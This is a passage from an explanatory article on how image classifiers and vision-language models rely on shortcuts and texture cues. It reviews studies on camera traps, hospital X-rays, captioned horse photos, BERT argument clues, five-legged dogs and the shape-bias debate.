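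Zhou and Firestone also tested adversarial 3D objects like the turtle. They showed 400 people three views of each object and asked them to choose between the network's wrong label and a random one. People picked the network's label 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the computed surfaces therefore hint at the wrong label, but someone told that a machine has made a mistake could pick "rifle" over "teapot" and still have no doubt that the object is a turtle.

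The experiments do count against the stronger claim that people can see nothing in what the network responds to. That claim is false for many fooling images and some visible alterations, but it may well be true of adversarial bugs, which mostly have no effect even on other networks.

A better test would let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) proposes a test with a "cannot tell" option and control pictures with random noise of the same overall size. It studies the reverse case, in which pictures are altered so heavily that people should no longer recognize the object, while the network still labels it correctly. So far it reports only computed stand-ins for human answers, so whether people stop recognizing the object before the network does remains untested.

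## The cow on the beach and the hospital X-ray as cases of shortcut learning

Networks also rely on cues that anyone can see, such as the grass under a cow or a caption in the corner of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a network could learn, including such shortcuts. Some rules don't fit the training pictures. Others fit them only by memorisation, so they fail on new pictures of the same kind. A shortcut works on both sets of pictures and fails only when the pictures change in a way that people consider irrelevant. The intended rule still works after such a change. The possible rules for the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position compare as follows.

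| Rule for "star" | Training pictures | Similar test pictures | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains a white pixel | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It matches a star from the training set | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It is at the top right or bottom left | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| It has many white pixels | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| It has the shape of a star | Works | Works | Works | Works |

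A changed test exposes only the shortcuts that the change disrupts. If the network had passed the test with moved shapes, it might still have been counting pixels, and only a test with resized shapes would have revealed that.

In the training pictures, position and size distinguished stars from moons every time, just as shape did, so nothing in the pictures favored shape. People prefer shape because they already know what "star" and "moon" mean. The network's wiring also mattered, because every pixel had its own connections. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional design, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would have kept the network from using position.

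### Animals in front of unfamiliar cameras

The cow on the beach is probably the best-known example of a shortcut, but Beery and colleagues used their cow photographs only as an illustration. Their experiment used pictures of wild animals in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stayed in one place, so its pictures shared a background. Each site also had its own mix of species, so a network could learn to associate certain animals with certain backgrounds.

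The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites, with 15 labels such as "coyote" and "bobcat". They trained a network on even-day pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten and on pictures from nine other sites. The network mislabelled 19.06 percent of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04 percent of those from new sites, although the region and the species were the same.

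It is less clear how much of this was due to the background. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate was 8.14 percent at familiar sites and 19.56 percent at new ones. Removing most of the background halved the gap, from about 22 points to about 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Lighting, camera type and angle also differed between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. Training on four times as many pictures from the same sites raised accuracy at new sites by less than three points.

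Programs that only had to draw a box around the animal did much better. Their score on a standard measure fell from about 77 to about 71 out of 100 on single pictures, and by less than one point when they could use short sequences of pictures. Beery and colleagues called the systems of the time "glorified pattern-matching machines", which describes naming animals better than finding them. Researchers still use these pictures, and *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savannah to see how a change of region affects it.

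### An X-ray network that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent in the NIH set. They used a third set, from Indiana, only for testing.

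They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network would get 1. The last row of the table is for a rule that ignores the picture and scores each X-ray by how common pneumonia is at its hospital. Within a single hospital, this rule gives every X-ray the same score, so it does no better than guessing.

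| Trained on | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Hospital name alone | 0.861 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals looks excellent on the mixture, where it scores 0.931. But within either hospital, it does about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's X-rays. It scores higher on the mixture because it ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones, which is often right whatever the lungs look like.

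The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't mean that the network suddenly got worse there. Its Indiana score is close to its score within Mount Sinai, and better than the other two networks managed in Indiana. The figure of 0.931 was misleading from the start. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough.)

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians put a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the token wasn't necessary, since most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

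To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall rate of 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9 percent for Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent for NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the camera traps provide, because the researchers changed how well the cue predicted the label while keeping the hospitals and the type of network the same.

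Geirhos and colleagues write that the original network made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too harsh, because the network scored 0.733 and 0.805 within single hospitals, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Some of the Mount Sinai score may come from another cue, since a network could also tell ward X-rays from emergency-room ones, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, against 32.8 percent in the emergency room). But that difference is too small to explain much of the score.

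Zech and colleagues also warn of a shortcut that testing at a new hospital might not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### A horse classifier that read the caption

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut in PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for about a decade. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a lower corner naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked backwards from a classifier's final score, dividing it among the pixels to produce a heat map of the regions that contributed most. For horses, the heat map was brightest over the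 text.

They confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the text from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the text to a picture of a sports car, its output changed from "car" to "horse".

This classifier used an older method, Fisher vectors, rather than a deep network. The method summarises the statistics of small patches and applies a linear rule to them. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network on the same pictures. Its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the text made practically no difference to its output. The two classifiers scored almost the same on horses, 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100, so the test gave no sign that one of them relied on captions. The researchers think the deep network did better partly because it had already trained on ImageNet, which has many more animals. The case is poor evidence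 against deep learning because the deep network didn't depend on the text, but it is excellent evidence that test scores can hide a shortcut.

But the deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue stripes, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane.

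Lapuschkin and colleagues also made heat maps for networks that played Breakout, the game in which, according to Marcus, a program had not grasped tunnelling. Early in training, the heat maps highlighted the ball, and soon afterwards the paddle. Later they highlighted the spots where tunnels go through the wall. The networks were therefore using more than the ball and the paddle, though this doesn't show that they knew what a wall was. The fully trained networks failed to launch a new ball after losing one, although they had learned to do so early in training.

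### Arguments and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied BERT, a language model Google released the year before. Their test gives a program a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the program must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

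BERT's best run got 77 percent right, only about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were surprised, because the task seems to require knowledge that nobody had given the model. They found that the wording helped predict the right answer. In 64 percent of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was the right one 61 percent of the time.

That word alone cannot explain BERT's score, because it pointed to the right answer only 52 percent of the time in the test items. Other common words and phrases, such as "are" and "cannot", were also clues. To test the combined effect of such clues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two assumptions without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to understand, but BERT's best run still got 71 percent right.

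They then gave every item a twin with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption correct. Any word that pointed to the right answer in one item pointed to the wrong one in its twin. On this balanced test, BERT's best run got 53 percent right and its average was 50 percent, the same as guessing. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The conclusion is fair for this task because, unlike the pneumonia model, BERT lost all its advantage over guessing once the clues stopped working. But BERT had only 1,210 training items, so the result is weak evidence about what it could have learned from better ones.

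### Why training produces shortcuts

A model can learn a shortcut only if the data contain a misleading regularity. Some of these regularities come from the world, where cows mostly stand on grass. Others come from how people assembled the data, like the captions on the horse photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this distinction, which affects how the problem can be fixed. Better sampling could remove the captions, but even a representative collection of cow photographs would contain a lot of grass.

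Training also does nothing to discourage the use of such regularities, because it rewards a correct answer equally whether the network used the grass or the animal. Once one cue works, the usual loss does little to make the network learn others. If half the cows are partly hidden but the grass is always visible, the grass may even predict the label better than the animal does.

That still leaves the question of why networks favour the shortcut when the intended cue is available and just as reliable. One reason is that they learn easy cues first. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested this with pictures made of two halves, like dominoes. The bottom half showed a coat or a dress, which was what the network should learn. The top half was a spurious cue that matched the label perfectly during training. In one version it showed an aeroplane or a car, which is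 harder to tell apart than a coat and a dress, and in another it showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier. (They judged difficulty by how many layers a network needed before its answer settled.)

Both networks got more than 99 percent right on ordinary test pictures. When the researchers blanked out the top half of each picture, the network trained with aeroplanes and cars still got 98.95 percent right, so it had used the clothes. The one trained with digits got 50.75 percent, which is no better than guessing. A spurious cue did harm only when it was easier than the intended one. But networks sometimes take a shortcut that is no easier to learn, so ease isn't the whole explanation.

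Animals and students take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Similarly, a student who memorises a chapter can beat one who understands it if the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. In both cases the test failed to measure what its designers wanted. The rats' success was no evidence of colour vision, but it wasn't evidence of stupidity either. (Geirhos and colleagues draw the cautious lesson, adapted from a rule in animal psychology called Morgan's Canon, that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its success.)

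### What a new last layer can recover

A network that uses a shortcut may also have learned the intended features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In 95 percent of the training pictures, waterbirds had water behind them and landbirds had land. An ordinary network got 98.1 percent right on average, but only 74.9 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

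In such a network, all the layers except the last turn the picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features, discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9 percent, slightly better than the best method they compared it with, which trained the whole network with extra weight on the hard combinations. Average accuracy fell to 94.2 percent, because the background had been useful for typical pictures.

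They also found that a network's score for a label was roughly the sum of a part due to the bird and a part due to the background:

$$\text{score}(x) \approx s_{\text{bird}}(x) + s_{\text{background}}(x).$$

If a cow classifier works in the same way, a cow on a beach might get 2 points towards "cow" for the animal and lose 3 for the sand. The total is −1, so the classifier gives another answer even though it detected the animal. If the last layer gave the background half as much weight, the total would be 0.5.

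In a more extreme test, each kind of bird always appeared against the same kind of background in the training pictures, so the background alone was enough to get every label right. The network got only 38.4 percent right on the worst combination of bird and background. But when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network got at least 94 percent of each kind of bird right without retraining. A network trained only on birds against grey did slightly better, at 95.5 percent.

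These networks had all trained first on ImageNet, which contains many birds. They may have already learned to recognize birds there, in which case the experiment shows only that learning a shortcut didn't erase that ability. To avoid this problem, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on domino pictures with an easy digit at the top. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it completely and got 0 percent right in the worst combination, where the two halves disagreed. If the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, a new last layer could still identify it with high accuracy. The method worked less well for cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn, unless the digit did not match the label in at least 1 percent of the training pictures. Other researchers have constructed tasks in which a network fails to represent a useful feature at all.

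Given these results, a network trained on many varied photographs probably has features that distinguish cows from other things, although Kirichenko and colleagues did not test the commercial service that missed the cow by the sea. Saying that a classifier "never learned what a cow is" is closer to the truth if it means that the classifier doesn't treat the word "cow" as referring to the animal rather than the meadow. The new last layer worked because people supplied balanced pictures, and so in effect indicated which of the network's features they cared about. The original pictures contained little or no information on that point, so we can't conclude much about what the network was capable of learning.

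Whether BERT learns more than the shortcut can differ from task to task. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a BERT model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "no" and "never" were the spurious cue. This raised its accuracy in the worst group from 65.9 to 74.7 percent. The model had therefore learned more about contradiction than its answers suggested, whereas Niven and Kao found no sign that BERT had learned anything about the arguments in their study beyond the clues.

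Other repairs change the features a network learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, 2025) find the part of a picture that a network depends on most, such as a swan's neck, hide it, and train the network to recognise the swan from what remains. This improved one widely used model's accuracy by 5.7 percent on ImageNet and by 18 percent on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of the same kinds of objects.

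### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and they have learned a great deal from text as well as images. They can therefore take another kind of shortcut, recognising the subject and recalling the usual answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested for this by altering pictures of familiar things. They used image-editing software to add a leg to 91 animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and they removed pieces from chessboards. People checked the results. The researchers then asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

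They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three models from OpenAI: o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. These were the average scores.

| Pictures | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 100 |
| Birds with three legs | 1.01 |
| Mammals with five legs | 2.50 |
| Altered car logos | 0.44 |
| Altered shoe logos | 17.57 |
| All seven kinds of test picture | 17.05 |

The best model overall, o4-mini, got 20.25 percent right. A model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without looking at its legs, so the perfect score on the originals doesn't show that the models could count legs. As with the stars and moons, two rules, here counting the legs and recalling how many the animal usually has, give the same answers until somebody changes the pictures.

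Of all the models' answers, 75.7 percent were exactly the one that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. Earlier studies had found that such models often count badly, but bad counting alone should produce a variety of wrong answers. Two further experiments also suggest that the models were recalling answers. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points.

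Recall from text cannot explain every mistake, however. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No online text could have described these grids, yet the models often reported that cell as if it fitted the pattern.

On some of the questions, average accuracy rose to about 40 percent as the models reasoned for longer, and then fell. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Their makers have since released several stronger generations, so the scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of current assistants.

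These mistakes are strange evidence that a model lacks understanding. The cow classifier went wrong because it relied on something that isn't part of being a cow. A model that says a three-legged chicken has two legs is relying on a true fact about chickens but failing to check the picture, much as a proofreader can miss a typo by seeing the word that ought to be there. A model that knew nothing about chickens would have had no reason to say "two".

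## The cat with elephant skin as the case for texture bias

Besides grass and captions, a network can use the animal's own surface as a shortcut. If every elephant in the training pictures has grey, wrinkled skin, a patch of skin may be enough to get the label right. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks trained on ImageNet worked this way. At the time, many researchers believed that networks combined edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into the shapes of whole objects.

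### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and oven. For an animal, the texture was typically a patch of skin or fur. For a bottle, which has no distinctive surface, it was many bottles packed together. All four networks in the study labelled every one of these pictures correctly. The researchers then used style transfer to combine the pictures into 1,280 cue-conflict images. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

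Ninety-seven people took part in the study's nine experiments, but only ten of them did the main cue-conflict task. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the networks' ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories. They then calculated the shape bias:

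$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The four networks, all convolutional, had much lower shape biases: 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Shape bias counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture, so it is not an accuracy, although The Register reported it as one. The two can differ widely. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on these images. Its answer matched the shape on 11.7 percent of the images, the texture on 48.4 percent and neither on 39.9 percent, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 percent.

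People found it hard to ignore shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group to click on the texture's category, the group still had a shape bias of about 70 percent, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). The networks' preference for texture was less stable, and it was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues made the conflicting images more simply, by filling an object's outline with a texture.

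The researchers also tested silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on them. A network that has seen only photographs may fail on drawings just because they are unfamiliar, so the researchers did not rely on this result. They designed the cue-conflict images to look more like photographs to avoid this problem.

### Recognising objects from small patches

Training puts little pressure on a network to learn whole shapes if small pieces of a picture are enough to classify it. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, networks that use only the contents of small square windows. For each window, a BagNet computes how strongly the contents suggest each label, then averages the results over the whole picture. It ignores where the windows are, so five loose wheels would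 give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

The pictures were 224 pixels wide. With windows 33 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses 87.6 percent of the time. With 17-pixel windows, it did so 80.5 percent of the time, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93 percent.

Some of the most useful patches were odd. A BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering, so it also mistook printed T-shirts for books. Other patches showed parts of the object itself, such as a flamingo's beak. A beak is not a texture in the sense of a repeating surface pattern, so a network can ignore an object's overall shape and still use more than texture.

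BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes, but ordinary networks might still use them. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for signs that ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They scrambled pictures with software that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. They also covered several parts of a picture at once. When the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for a BagNet. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts affected each other more. VGG-16 also had the lowest shape bias of the four networks in the cue-conflict experiment, so it fits the theory best and may not be typical.

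### Training on painted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, to see whether a network could learn to use shape instead. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur roughly keeps its outline, but its surface might have the brushstrokes of a landscape or a portrait, so texture no longer helps to predict the label.

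Training on these stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. Small patches were of little use for classifying them. A BagNet with 9-pixel windows had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 percent of stylised ones when it was trained and tested on those. ResNet-50 reached 79 percent on the stylised pictures. The same kind of network can therefore learn to rely on larger structures if its training pictures require it.

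The retrained network also handled most distortions better, such as noise and low contrast, although it was not trained on any of them. It did worse with blur, perhaps because it had come to depend on sharp edges. The researchers then used a standard test with fifteen kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and image compression. The table gives error scores on this test (lower is better) and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

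| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary network on ten of the fifteen corruptions, but it did so badly on the other five that its average was slightly worse. Training on both kinds of picture gave the clearest improvement. A network trained on both and then given a final round of training on ordinary pictures was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary network, and better at locating objects in a separate test.

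Geirhos acknowledged to The Register that the new training did not solve the problem of adversarial examples. The paper and its appendix report no test with computed attacks, so they do not show whether attacks became harder. It isn't surprising that the weakness remained, because stylised pictures discourage a network from using texture but don't penalise it for detecting shapes in a way that a tiny computed change can disrupt.

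### How cropping and colour affect the bias

The success of Stylized-ImageNet suggested that the training pictures caused the bias, and Hermann and colleagues investigated the cause further. They first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues, using the shape as the correct label in one version and the texture in another. One set used a type of picture that psychologists have used since the 1970s, a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

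A common training technique partly explains the texture bias. Engineers often cut a random piece out of each training picture, enlarge it and keep the original label, which raises accuracy on new pictures. The piece can be as small as 8 percent of the picture, so one cut from an elephant photograph might contain only skin, and the network then has to learn that skin means "elephant". When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the centre of each picture instead of a random piece, its shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, but its accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent.

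They then returned to random pieces and made colour and fine detail less reliable by distorting the colours, blurring some pictures and adding noise to some. This raised the shape bias to 36.1 percent. It reached 48.7 percent when each piece also had to cover at least 64 percent of the picture. With more frequent changes and three times as much training, it reached 62.2 percent. This last network chose shape more often than texture, though it had never seen a stylised picture. As before, the higher shape bias came with lower ordinary accuracy, in this case 71.1 percent.

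Hermann and colleagues also varied the network's design and the task it trained on, but these changes made less difference. Even networks modelled on the primate visual system had a strong texture bias. But the researchers could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. As in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with birds and backgrounds, a network can detect a cue and still give it little weight in the final answer.

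These results suggest that texture bias comes mostly from a particular kind of training, and they are evidence against the idea that the networks were unable to learn shape. They also point to a fairly ordinary reason why people and networks differed, which is that they learned from different examples. People see objects in all kinds of light and at many distances, and children don't learn the word "elephant" mainly from close-ups of skin.

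### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, doubted that the networks had a texture bias at all and found three faults in the cue-conflict test. The texture sources also contained colours and small shapes, as in the crowd of bottles. The software spread the texture over both the object and the background, so it filled more of the picture. The icons that people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

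They removed one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy was left. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of parts, which they called local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

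| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues found that the basic ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy when they reduced texture, but only 28 percent when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With newer training methods, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, came very close to people on every measure.

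The comparison between the columns isn't quite fair because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. Shuffling also creates sharp false edges between the tiles, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2 percent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 percent, so the network did depend on texture more than people did, and the paper's title is too strong for this result.

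The shuffling experiment is also compatible with the work on BagNets. In the finer grid, each tile was about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window fits inside a tile in only 5 of 37 positions across and 5 of 37 down, so less than 2 percent of windows would avoid an edge between tiles. A BagNet would therefore probably do badly on these pictures too, even though it doesn't use overall shape. Both studies suggest that the older networks relied on pieces a few dozen pixels wide, though they use different names for the pieces. As the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine in 2019, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale."

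### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with both the pictures and the formula. In some cue-conflict images, one cue has almost disappeared. In one, elephant skin hides the keys of a keyboard so thoroughly that nobody could tell what the shape is. People asked to identify the textures agreed poorly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the shapes, the score was 0.73. A network cannot show a preference between two cues if only one of them is recognisable.

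The formula also doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue. Suppose one model gives the shape's category for 8 percent of the images and the texture's for 2 percent, while another gives them for 80 and 20 percent. Both have a shape bias of 80 percent, but the first gives neither category for 90 percent of the images. A model's shape bias can also rise simply because the model has become worse at recognising textures.

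Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the possible answers. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test without rabbits records "cat". When every label counted, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified the shape in 4 percent of the images and the texture in 21 percent, on average. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. The formula therefore gives the same networks, on the same pictures, a shape bias of 16 percent with every label and 40 percent with the restricted list.

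The researchers built a replacement test with 6,000 pictures. Ten categories, such as hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry, test texture. Each cue is scored separately by where the right label falls in the network's full ranking, so second place earns a half and hundredth place a hundredth. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the researchers chose categories in which people and networks could easily recognise the cue. The new test shows that ResNet-50 can use both kinds of cue when each is clear, but it is less informative about which cue the network follows when they disagree, which was the original question.

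Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measure the use of overall shape more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated sixteen square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model that ignores their arrangement cannot tell them apart. A model scores only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

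Training on stylised pictures raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. The retrained network of 2018 may therefore have learned to ignore texture without becoming much better at recognising whole objects. It must have learned to use features larger than a BagNet's windows, since BagNets did so badly on the stylised pictures, but those features could still be smaller than the whole shape. Its shape bias also may not be what made it more resistant to noise. A 2021 study by Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and others, cited by Burgert and colleagues, suggests that stylised pictures can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

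### Shape and texture in newer models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on the anagrams, and the best came close to human scores. The top scorers were vision transformers, a newer design that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. Training also mattered. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6 percent, while a similar one called SigLIP, trained on pictures with text, scored 77.8 percent. Their ordinary ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at about 76 and 75 percent.

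The researchers also examined the middle layers of DINOv2, a high-scoring model trained on pictures without labels. When they let each part of the picture receive information only from its close neighbours, the anagram score dropped sharply. Letting it receive information only from more distant parts made little or no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Kim and colleagues likewise found that DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP favour shape on their replacement test.

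Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent, so all of them followed shape more often than texture, though none came close to the 96 percent for people. Written instructions could change this bias somewhat. Different prompts moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent but barely changed how often it recognised one of the two cues, so its encoding of the picture must have contained information about both.

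Models that learn to generate pictures can prefer shape even more strongly. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that they lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, image generators used as classifiers were the only known models with a shape bias as high as people's.

Psychologists first studied shape bias in children, who tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave a similar task to GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models. The models saw an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated some of the same pairs. People and models both rated changes of shape as less acceptable than changes of texture. But the models'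 ratings were too high overall, and they accepted many altered objects that people rejected.

A test with silhouettes seems to support the opposite conclusion. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) compared 26 vision-language models on full-colour pictures and on plain white shapes against a black background. In a set of 1,160 characters from the Pokémon games, GPT-4.1 named 79.0 percent in colour but only 49.5 percent from silhouettes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2 to 23.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1 to 53.1 percent. The researchers call the drop a "Texture Bias Cliff".

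This name assumes too much, because a silhouette lacks colour, background and every contour inside the outline, such as eyes or a folded wing, as well as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted those inner contours as part of shape. Silhouettes are also unfamiliar pictures, which is why the 2018 study did not rely on them, and Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that the low resolution of their silhouettes may explain some of the errors. The drop also varied greatly with the objects. On a collection of thin objects, sixteen open models averaged 47.5 percent with full pictures and 46.5 percent with silhouettes. The results show that many models are poor at naming things from an outline, but not that they prefer texture when both texture and outline are available.

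### What is left of "AI sees textures"

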